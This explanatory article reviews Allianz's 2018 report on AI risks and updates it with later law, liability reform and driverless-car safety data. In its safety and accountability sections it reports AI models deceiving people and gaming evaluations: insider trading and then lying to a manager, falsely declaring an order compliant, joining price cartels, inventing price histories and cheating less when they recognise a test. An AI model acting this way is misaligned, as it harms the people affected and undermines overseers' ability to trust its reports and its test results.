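# The Allianz report "The Rise of Artificial Intelligence: Future Outlook and Emerging Risks" (2018)

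## The 2018 report and its five areas of concern

Allianz's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence* is a 24-page report from March 2018 on what AI could mean for society, business and insurance. Allianz Global Corporate & Specialty (AGCS), the arm of the German insurance group that insures companies, published it and now trades as Allianz Commercial. AGCS took in €7.4 billion in premiums in 2017 and insured more than three quarters of the Fortune Global 500. It wrote the report for businesses like these, and had a commercial interest in the subject because insurers sell cover against the risks they describe. Allianz (2018) launched the report on 22 March with a press release about "new loss and liability scenarios". The credits list Michael Bruch, head of emerging trends at AGCS, Ralf Grosser, a partner at Allianz Consulting, and Michele Lagioia, an affiliate of the Italian Association for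 Artificial Intelligence.

A corporate insurer covers a company's own losses, such as a burnt warehouse or the income lost while a factory stands idle, and the damages it owes to others, which depend on liability law. Under negligence, the injured party must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm even if nobody was careless. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm that defective products cause.

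### Weak AI, strong AI and the year 2040

"The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" divides AI into weak and strong. Weak AI works within a limited domain, such as driving a car, recommending a product or making a medical diagnosis. One example in the report is Allie, a chatbot that answers Allianz customers' questions. Strong AI is hypothetical. A box in the text defines it as a machine with consciousness, sentience and mind, or one that approaches human cognitive abilities. The main text requires only that the system generalise and solve unfamiliar problems as people do, and the rest of the report does not rely on AI being conscious.

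A chart in the report presents the five areas of concern as concerns about strong AI, but most of the business losses Allianz describes could happen without it. Examples include a programming error that repeats across many machines, a half-day outage at a cloud provider, and a hacker taking over connected equipment. A risk manager in 2018 could have treated the five areas as distant concerns, even though much of the list already applied to software their company was running.

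AGCS expected strong AI on the market "around 2040". The date goes back to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey from 2012 and 2013. The two philosophers asked about 550 people by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They received 170 replies, with median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. AGCS therefore presented the median year for a 50% chance as the expected date, and it left out the spread of answers. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because some respondents gave very late dates. Another 28 replies said the chance would never reach 90%. One group also had a large influence on the overall median, since 72 of the replies came from participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose own median was 2040. The median among the most-cited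 AI researchers was 2050.

Forecasts from 2026 fall on both sides of 2040, ranging from within about two years to around mid-century, and forecasters still define the milestone in different ways. The line between weak and strong AI has blurred since 2018. According to the Allianz report, a system able to drive would need more computing power before it could pick stocks or play chess. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra trade shares and look for market manipulation in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the same model manages a simulated vending-machine business. Specialised software has kept some of its advantage, though. A simple statistical classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on 900 labelled examples scored 89.2% at spotting manipulation, on a measure that counts both missed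 cases and false alarms. The best of four language models, which were given no examples, scored 70.9%.

### From six fields of impact to five areas of concern

Allianz sorts the effects of AI into six fields: the economy, politics, mobility, healthcare, security and defence, and the environment. It also identifies five areas of concern that cut across these fields: software accessibility, safety, accountability, liability and ethics. On liability, Allianz notes that the law cannot hold an AI system responsible for its decisions, and proposes an expert agency to certify AI products. It discusses vulnerability to attack mainly as a business risk, not as one of the five areas.

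The report introduces the five areas with two stories meant to show that developers cannot always foresee harm. In the first, Microsoft ended its 2016 Twitter experiment with the chatbot Tay in less than a day because Tay posted racist and sexist messages. The second story is that Facebook shut down two chatbots after they developed their own language, for which the report cites a Daily Mail article of 31 July 2017.

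Facebook's researchers had been training bots to negotiate, and the bots drifted out of normal English. A company spokesperson told eWEEK, in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, that the researchers stopped the drift because it "wasn't what they set out to investigate". They could have prevented it by awarding points for English. Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how some outlets turned a reprogramming into a shutdown. One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, attacked the coverage the same day the Daily Mail ran its piece. A day later, The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) described them as "dumb bots" exchanging bits of information. These corrections appeared seven months before the AGCS report. The true story would have served the report better because it shows a system pursuing the goal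 its designers had set and dropping something they had taken for granted.

The report uses computer scientist Stuart Russell's term "value alignment problem" for the difficulty of matching an AI system's goals to those of people. Its sources on AI safety are much stronger than those for its economic projections, which rely on consultancies such as Accenture and McKinsey. On safety, it cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley that became a standard reference, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on openness in AI development.

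### Software accessibility

Software accessibility concerns whether AI code should be open to the public or closed. According to Allianz, almost anyone can develop AI, because it "does not generally require huge monetary funding" and anyone can build on the code in public repositories. This means more people could misuse it, with the gravest risks in cyber security, defence and medicine.

AGCS still sees considerable advantages in openness. It speeds up development, spreads the benefits, and makes it less likely that a few companies control AI and do damage by accident. It also lets outsiders, including insurers, audit the software. AGCS has a commercial interest in this last argument, but the argument is reasonable, because underwriters cannot price the risks of software that only its developer can inspect. The case for closing the code is that it keeps strong AI away from people who mean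 harm. But AGCS adds that if the code is closed and the leading developer builds something harmful, everyone else may be too far behind to produce countermeasures.

The Allianz report draws here on Bostrom's 2017 article on openness but leaves out another drawback the article describes. Sharing code and science shrinks the leading developer's advantage, and a developer with rivals close behind is less able to slow down for safety. Bostrom judged the short-term effects of openness mostly good and the long-term effects much harder to judge.

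The premise about money holds for using AI but not for training the leading models. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Running a finished model is much cheaper. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees for a simulated year of business with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Some developers also give away models they paid to train. The Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek have published the weights of models (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them.

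The 2018 debate was about code, but the weights turned out to be the scarce and expensive part. This complicates the audit argument, because an insurer with the weights can test a model as often as it likes but still cannot see what data it was trained on.

### Safety

Allianz uses "safety" to mean testing a system in conditions close to the real world, so that faults in its goals are found before release. It is concerned that the race to market tempts developers to test too little. Its example is an investment agent told to maximise profit within a certain category of risk. In the test environment, the agent can choose only among a few assets picked by its developers, and it performs to specification. In the real world it has many more options, and it discovers that returns are highest if it first puts the capital into illegal activities.

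The objective covers profit and risk but omits the law. The test contained no illegal option, so it could not have exposed this omission however long it ran.

The agent that AGCS imagined had no rule against what it did, but in a 2023 simulation GPT-4 often broke a rule it had been given. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, of the research group Apollo Research, had GPT-4 work as a stock trader, put it under pressure to perform and gave it a tip about a coming merger. The scenario made clear that management disapproved of insider trading. GPT-4 often traded on the tip anyway, then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

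Luo and colleagues tested newer models in 2026, with the trading rules written into every prompt. Each session began with $100,000 and ran for ten days, with three decisions a day. Separate software checked every order and blocked those that broke a rule or that the account could not support. On average, it blocked 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Anthropic's Claude Fable and 18.9% from Moonshot's Kimi K3. For Astra, the rate was 14.6% when the prompt described an aggressive trader and 3.2% when it described a conservative one. All three models had a higher share of orders blocked when instructed to maximise profit than when given a neutral instruction.

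These comparisons are rough because prices moved differently between conditions. A blocked order may also be a simple mistake, because some orders depended on account details that the prompt omitted. But one record contained all the relevant facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share had risen 15.4%, far beyond the 10% daily limit, then submitted a sale at that price and declared the order compliant.

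Andon Labs gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can, sometimes in competition with other models. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games, although price-fixing is a crime in the United States. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it sent suppliers invented price histories, in one case by multiplying the prices it had paid by about 0.79. GPT-6 Astra earned the most, an average of $15,515, and never lied, so high profits did not depend on such conduct.

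AGCS's remedy was to test AI in conditions that resemble the real world, but it did not foresee that a model may recognise the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) described a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

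Anthropic's audits suggest that the effect extends beyond one task. The company looks inside its models for signs that they treat a situation as a test, and in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 it linked such signs to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little on how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who wants to insure or certify a system based on its test results would need that information.

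### Accountability

In the report, accountability means that people can inspect, explain and audit an AI system's decisions. Allianz wants oversight bodies, including lawyers, AI experts and users, to be able to review both the data and the process behind a decision, mainly because of bias. According to the report, training data usually come from people and contain their prejudices, which AI systems then tend to amplify. Allianz cites a 2017 article in *Science*, which found that software trained on ordinary text picks up human-like biases. The claim that AI systems amplify these biases is stronger and needs other evidence.

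"The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" also overstates what transparency can do about bias, saying it "would ensure that the outcome is unbiased and impartial". Transparency helps people find bias but doesn't remove it. A lender could publish exactly how it scores applicants and still score some of them unfairly.

The report later names human supervisors, who control the system and explain its decisions, as probably the best way to manage the risk. An experiment by Luo and colleagues gives some reason for caution. They asked four models to audit 128 orders that the trading software had blocked. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of them when it saw only the rules, the state of the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. An explicit instruction to check the order brought the number down to 2, and Fable rejected no valid orders in any of these conditions.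 The other three models showed no clear effect. Because these supervisors were machines, the result is only a warning about human supervision, but checking an action against the rule before reading the reasons for it is an easy precaution.

"The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" also treats a "right to explanation" of automated decisions as though the law already gave it to everyone. Its source, a 2016 paper by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, found such a right in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that took effect in May 2018. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disputed this in 2017, pointing out that the word "explanation" occurs only in the regulation's non-binding preamble. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the three took to mean a general account of how a system works, not the reasons for a particular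 decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since largely recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2023 it held that a credit score counts as an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the ruling left open how much the person may learn. The court addressed that question on 27 February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone operator in Austria had turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation good enough to understand the decision and challenge it. The company must explain its procedure and principles but need not hand over the algorithm, and closed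 proceedings are available where trade secrets prevent open disclosure, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, but it is less clear when people can use it. The Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and EU lawmakers have postponed the obligations for those to December 2027 and August 2028, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. AGCS was therefore early and too sweeping. The right that exists today is European and covers automated decisions with serious consequences for the person.

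### Ethics

The ethics area covers decisions that have no objectively best answer. Allianz gives the example, citing a 2012 article called "Granny and the robots", of a robot whose task is to maximise the well-being of an elderly woman with Parkinson's disease. The robot looks after her continuously and steers her away from anything that could injure her. It begins to control when she can leave her apartment, to reduce the risk of falls. Her risk of injury goes down and her physical condition does not worsen, but she sees fewer people and becomes depressed.

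Part of this problem also arose with the investment agent. The designers wanted well-being, and the robot pursued the part of it that is easy to count. They could add mood and company to the goal, but they would then have to decide how much extra risk of a fall an afternoon with friends is worth, which no measurement can settle. The obvious person to ask is the woman herself, but the report never suggests this. It holds that neither developers nor the law can set objective rules for such cases, so the system must judge from the context. This understates how much the law already settles. An adult who is capable of deciding may generally accept the risk of a fall, and a human carer who locked her in would be held accountable.

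"The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" suggests having AI systems learn right from wrong by watching people, so that they become more virtuous by human standards the longer they watch. But it immediately adds that people have prejudices and biases, an objection it also raises against training data under accountability. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposed avoiding this problem by having the machine work out what people want, which is often different from what they do, and remain uncertain enough about the answer to accept correction.

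"The Rise of Artificial Intelligence" attributes much of the trouble to AI's inability to comprehend abstract concepts such as loyalty, happiness or hurt. That explanation is now dated, since a current language model can write a perceptive paragraph on the loneliness of a woman who never leaves her apartment. But this ability doesn't show that a robot running on the model would let her out. The trading model, for example, quoted the price limit and then submitted an order that breached it.

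## The proposal to certify AI systems and divide liability

If the care robot in the ethics example injured the woman it looks after, someone would have to pay. The law cannot hold an AI system responsible, and its maker is liable for defects in design or manufacture. But a system may also do harm through a decision that follows from its own "interpretation of reality", and Allianz says current law has no explicit liable party for such decisions. Courts could settle these cases one by one, but this could become expensive and inefficient as claims increased.

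Allianz proposes an expert agency to certify AI systems. Makers and sellers of certified systems would have limited liability. Makers and sellers of uncertified systems would face strict liability that is joint and several, so an injured party could recover the whole loss from any one of them. The case for the proposal depends on whether existing law leaves a gap.

### Does the law leave nobody liable?

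A faulty interpretation is hard to separate from a faulty design. If a warehouse robot mistakes a crouching worker for a box and runs into him, it has misread its surroundings, but it did so with sensors its maker chose, after training and tests its maker ran. Since 1985, European product liability law has treated a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A robot that runs into workers lacks that safety, so the victim does not have to find the wrong line of code.

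Negligence is harder to establish. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and it hurt no one in an enormous number of tests. Nobody can find out whether it mistook the infant for rubbish or concluded that the home would stay cleaner if it stopped the infant from making a mess.

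The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the accident. That defence is weak, because the law requires them to foresee only the kind of harm, however unlikely, and not exactly how it happens. But the family would still have to prove that the makers failed to take reasonable care, so a negligence claim would fail if the makers took every reasonable precaution. The family could still bring a product liability claim, because the robot is a physical product.

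English law also mostly rules out strict liability for pure software. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of legal experts, published a statement on AI harms. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with most cases. Careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow applications may often owe a duty of care to the people affected. Developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when someone else puts the model to an untested use. Strict liability typically applies only where the AI is part of a tangible product.

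The Law Gazette reported that Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, discussed two remaining gaps. Someone may deploy an AI system reasonably and still cause harm, and a victim may struggle to prove what caused the harm. Lavy thought the causation gap "more theoretical than real", since courts have dealt with similar problems in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, where victims often cannot show which employer's asbestos made them ill.

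Long supply chains add to the uncertainty. In another of the Law Commission's examples, a healthcare provider uses a diagnostic system that several companies helped to build, and the system makes an error. The provider probably owes its patients a duty of care but may have used the system exactly as intended. The company that prepared the training data may have contributed more to the error, but it is unclear whether a company so far removed from the patient owes them a duty of care.

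Allianz was therefore right that a victim can end up with nobody to hold liable. But this usually happens because everyone took reasonable care and strict liability does not cover the product. It makes little difference whether the harmful decision came from the system's interpretation of reality. As the Law Commission points out, people also cause harm for which nobody is liable, so such a gap justifies reform only if it defeats the purposes of liability.

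Allianz's claim about the cost of litigation rests on evidence from the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales. A 2016 report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted the society's warning that judge-made law develops only after something has gone wrong, which can be "very expensive and stressful for all those affected". The warning applies best to the first few cases, because each ruling makes later disputes easier to settle, but Allianz applied it to large numbers of claims.

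### What Scherer proposed

Allianz took its proposal almost word for word from *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2016 article by the American lawyer Scherer in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Scherer had posted a first version online in May 2015. The report and the article both contain the phrase "uncertified programs that are offered for commercial sale or use", and the words around it match closely. Allianz cites the article in a footnote but uses no quotation marks.

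Allianz's few changes to Scherer's proposal affect its meaning. Scherer limited the liability of the makers and sellers of "agency-certified AI programs". Allianz wrote "AI-based products", which, read literally, also covers uncertified products. Scherer also wanted the legislature to set the liability rules by statute, but in Allianz's version the agency sets them. This would give an unelected body far more power than Scherer intended, because it would decide who pays for injuries.

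Scherer called the statute the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. The agency would have a board that defines AI and sets safety standards, and a staff that judges whether particular systems meet them. A developer would test its system and then give the agency the complete source code, a description of the test environments, the results and any other information relevant to safety. The agency would run its own tests and could restrict a certificate to certain settings.

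The agency could not ban a system. A developer could sell one without a certificate, but would then be strictly liable for any harm, together with everyone else who distributed, sold or operated it. If the system was certified, an injured party would have to prove negligence. Scherer meant only this by "limited liability". Allianz repeats the phrase without explaining it, and insurers could easily take it to mean a cap on damages. The negligence rule makes claims less likely to succeed but does not limit their size.

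The Allianz report doesn't mention the proposal's rule against bans or its remaining provisions. One of these is a fund, financed by the agency's fees or by Congress, for people who win a negligence claim over a certified system but cannot collect because the firms are insolvent. The agency would also have to publish a report, like those on air accidents, after each successful claim over a certified design. These reports would be useful to insurers because they would explain why certified systems fail.

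The report also omits the duty to disclose source code, which is surprising because Allianz wanted outsiders to be able to audit AI. Without this duty, the agency would depend heavily on what developers chose to tell it.

Scherer also proposed exempting supervised testing from strict liability. A system under test has no certificate, so without the exemption a developer would face the greatest legal risk while trying to make the system safe. The exemption would cover only closed environments, and the rules might, for example, forbid tests on networked computers or on robots that can move objects. This restriction is hard to reconcile with Allianz's demand for tests that resemble the real world, because a system could be certified without ever having been connected to the internet.

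Courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm was still the one the agency had certified. If not, the judge would identify the point at which someone changed it. Firms responsible for the system before that point would keep their protection, while those responsible after it would face strict liability. Developers now update AI products so often that this question could become the main dispute in many cases. Scherer suggested a quicker review for new versions, modelled on the approval of generic medicines.

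Scherer also listed several alternatives. One was to require the manufacturers and operators of AI systems to buy insurance, so that premiums would reflect the risk. Oddly, Allianz, an insurer, borrowed the certification scheme but discussed mandatory insurance only for cars.

### An invented loss of 10 million euros

In a hypothetical case, an AI-controlled crane knocks down part of a neighbouring factory, and the factory's owner loses €10 million. A court holds the firm that developed the crane's software 60% responsible, the firm that built the crane 30% and the firm that sold it 10%. The software developer is insolvent and has no assets or insurance.

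If the system has no certificate, the factory owner can demand the full €10 million from the builder, or even from the seller, without proving that anyone was careless. Whichever firm pays can then seek a contribution from the other. If the law divides the developer's €6 million between these two solvent firms in proportion to their own shares of responsibility, the builder bears €7.5 million and the seller €2.5 million. The seller then bears a quarter of the loss, although it was only 10% responsible.

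If the system is certified, the owner must prove negligence. If all three firms took reasonable care, the owner gets nothing, even from the fund, which pays only claimants who have won their case. If only the builder was careless, it owes the €10 million.

The result is stranger if only the insolvent developer was careless, because the owner wins in court but collects nothing. Under Scherer's wording, the fund pays only if all the firms involved in developing or operating the system are insolvent, and at least the builder is solvent. If the insolvency test covered only the firms found liable, the fund would pay the whole €10 million, which is probably closer to what Scherer wanted.

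Companies might apply for certificates because a careful builder with one would avoid a bill of €7.5 million, and a careful seller would have good reason to refuse uncertified cranes. But Allianz's argument contains a contradiction. Allianz wanted certification because some AI decisions might leave nobody liable, yet nobody is liable for a certified system either when everyone was careful. The factory owner or its property insurer would bear the loss, and the insurer would have no one to recover the money from.

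### Can an agency judge what is safe?

Scherer recognised that the agency might lack the right experts. Research in AI changes direction, so people who understand today's systems may misjudge tomorrow's, and companies can outbid a regulator for the few who know a new technology well. The article's own list of required disclosures now shows the problem. It begins with source code, but the behaviour of a current model depends mostly on its weights and training data, which the developer would have to disclose only under the heading of other safety information. Scherer's best reply is that judges and juries know less about AI than the agency would, and they hear from experts whom the two sides have picked.

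The agency would also need a definition of AI, and Scherer notes that a leading textbook offers eight. The agency would write its own, revise it regularly and have the legislature approve it. This would keep the definition current but give companies a reason to lobby over every revision, because a product just outside the definition would escape the special strict liability. The UK taskforce chose a definition that depends less on the state of the technology. SCL reports that the taskforce treats AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and concentrates on what makes autonomy a legal problem, such as unpredictable outputs and reasoning that outsiders cannot follow.

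John Danaher, a legal scholar, argued in an article for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that an agency would struggle to certify AI systems as safe if they can act in ways their designers did not anticipate. Certifying systems only for narrow uses would reduce the problem. But the objection is stronger now, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

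Danaher also pointed out that the developers may be a loose network of people in many countries, with no company to regulate and no plan to sell a product. Strict liability would still apply to a business that operated or sold their software, but not to people who used it privately. Danaher thought the scheme was "probably better than nothing", though not enough for anyone who fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

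*Regulating the Risks of AI*, by the law professor Margot Kaminski, makes a broader criticism of regulation that tries to reduce risks in advance. Such regulation typically does not compensate injured people, and the kind that governments usually apply to AI lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. Scherer's full design partly answers this criticism because it keeps the lawsuits and adds the fund and the published reports, but of these, Allianz's summary includes only the lawsuits.

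### Europe extends strict liability

The EU has widened strict liability without easing it for certified products. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*), but some will be late. As of 4 December, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

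The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply a security update, as long as it controls the software. The 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, required courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after deployment when deciding whether it is defective, as does the final text. Courts may also presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Together these rules close much of the gap that Allianz described, at least for people who suffer injury or damage to their belongings.

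Companies gain much less from the directive because it compensates only natural persons, so the factory owner in the invented case could not use it. It also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) distinguishes the strict liability of a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand, which extends to harm to people, from responsibility for money the agent loses for its user. JPMorgan, for instance, makes the customer bear its agent's losses. The corporate clients of an insurer like AGCS therefore face more claims under the directive but cannot bring any themselves.

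Certification affects liability only when a product has failed to meet a requirement. A court presumes that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, but it does not presume that a product that meets the rules is free of defects.

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The directive would have helped with fault-based claims, including those by companies, mainly by making it easier to obtain evidence and establish causation. It did not offer lighter liability for certified systems either. No replacement is in force, but in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. A leading centre-right member answered that the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei,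 one of the Socialists, discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

### American bills, from protection to permission

Two American bills from 2025 came closer to Scherer's bargain. Under California's SB 813, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI systems, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, was based on disclosure instead. Developers who published technical documentation would have gained immunity from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. Neither bill passed that year. Both would have protected developers who took part without imposing strict liability on those who did not, so they lacked the part of Scherer's scheme that helps victims.

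The main federal bills of 2026 rely on evaluation and government control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The version its sponsors introduced in July mainly required independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The summary of that version did not mention protection from lawsuits in return. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, but would not lighten their liability in return.

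The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its three House sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft combines government evaluation with liability for harm that a model's unintended actions cause to third parties. The liability appears to be in addition to the evaluation, whereas Scherer would have reduced liability for systems that passed. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that another House Democrat proposed in October to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

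All three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would let the government block dangerous models. Scherer did not give the agency that power, fearing it would stifle innovation, but acknowledged that approval before sale, as with medicines, might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

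## Driverless cars, the report's case study

Cars are the only product whose insurance Allianz discussed in detail. It expected driverless cars to be the most influential use of AI and gave them a two-page case study, where it predicted 90% fewer road accidents and a "penetration rate" of 5% by 2030. In a separate passage, it predicted that liability would move from drivers to manufacturers and software suppliers, and that compulsory motor insurance would expand to include product liability. It also warned that a series of accidents could trigger a recall across several manufacturers and countries.

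### Two borrowed forecasts

The accident figure comes from McKinsey's 2015 article *Ten ways autonomous driving could redefine the automotive world*. Road crashes cost the US economy $212 billion in 2012, and McKinsey calculated that reducing accidents "by up to 90 percent" would have saved about $190 billion. The calculation illustrated what such a reduction would be worth, and it included driver-assistance systems as well as driverless cars. Allianz dropped the "up to" and called the accident figure a prediction. It also took a 60% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from the same article, where the figure refers to vehicles in places such as mines and farms.

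The 5% figure is based on a 2016 forecast by the research firm IHS Automotive. According to Automotive Fleet's *Autonomous Vehicle Sales to Reach 21M by 2035* (2016), IHS expected nearly 600,000 autonomous vehicles to be sold in 2025 and sales to grow 43% a year after that. At that rate, sales would reach about 3.6 million in 2030, or 4.3% of the 82.9 million vehicles sold worldwide in 2015 (Fortune, 2016). The 5% is therefore probably a share of new car sales. The share of cars on the road would be much smaller, because most cars last more than a decade.

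Even if driverless cars covered 5% of all miles and crashed 90% less often than human drivers, total accidents would fall by only about 4.5%, which is not enough to reach the accident figure.

### Crashes and claims per mile

Most of the public evidence on the safety of driverless cars is about Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo's cars led to nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The study also compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, many of which brake automatically in an emergency, and found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims (Waymo, 2024). But Waymo helped to write the study,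 and there were so few injury claims that two more would have doubled the total.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, published a more independent comparison in July 2026. Crashes were hard to count fairly because until 2025 companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that researchers reviewed 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that a reasonable driver would have reported to the police.

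Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars in driverless operation, over about 50 million miles. People drove 222 billion miles in the same places, and at their crash rate Waymo would have had about 200 crashes. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

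A month before the IIHS study, Waymo (2026) published its own figures for more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, and 82% fewer with any injury. Waymo's safety data page lists the 94% reduction as 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three where human drivers would have had 50. Even 220 million miles is too short a distance to compare deaths separately, since Americans average a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

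McKinsey's hypothetical 90% is close to Waymo's own result for serious injuries, but well above the IIHS result for crashes in general. It is unclear how other companies compare with Waymo, because they do not publish their driverless miles, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates.

### Taxis instead of private cars

In 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is less than 0.01%. Other companies also run driverless taxis, particularly in China. *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026) reported the start of a British service in September.

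Private buyers have far less choice than IHS expected. They can easily get partial automation, which requires the driver to stay alert. But according to IIHS, cars that don't need constant supervision, as long as someone is ready to take over, are very rare. No car can drive itself under all conditions. Carmakers would have to go from almost no sales to millions within four years to reach 5% by 2030.

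Driverless taxis also change who buys the insurance. Allianz had in mind a motorist who hands control to the car and whose insurer seeks compensation from the manufacturer after an accident. A driverless taxi company insures a fleet and often runs the driving software itself, so its insurer may have no separate software supplier to claim against.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

Allianz supported its prediction about motor insurance by citing *Pathway to Driverless Cars* (2016), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport. The consultation proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability. According to Traffic Technology Today's *UK government announces major consultation to prepare for driverless technologies*, the insurer would pay the victim, then reclaim the money from the car company if the vehicle was at fault.

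The Allianz report described only this plan, which the government had changed 14 months earlier in its response to the consultation, the Department for Transport's *Pathway to driverless cars* (2017). As Pinsent Masons explains, ministers chose a "single insurer model", which makes the insurer directly responsible for compensating victims, and left product liability law as it was.

Parliament adopted the new model in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, four months after Allianz published the report. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer is liable for the damage. The victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective.

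Suppose a car is driving itself through Leeds at dusk and turns across the path of a cyclist who has no lights. The cyclist's injuries cost £200,000, and a court finds the cyclist a quarter to blame, so the car's insurer owes £150,000. If the car's records show that a person was driving instead, the cyclist needs to prove that the driver was negligent, but the same insurer would normally pay.

The insurer can then recover its money from anyone who would have been liable to the cyclist. If a defect in the car caused the crash, this will usually be the manufacturer. If the owner failed to install an update they knew was critical for safety, the insurer must still pay the cyclist but can reclaim the money from the owner as far as the policy allows. It could also refuse to pay for the owner's injuries if the policy says so.

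If the car had no defect and nobody was careless, the insurer bears the £150,000. The owner of the factory knocked down by the certified crane would have received nothing in the same situation. The 2018 Act therefore closes the gap that worried Allianz, at least for road accidents, by giving the victim someone to claim from before anyone has settled who was at fault.

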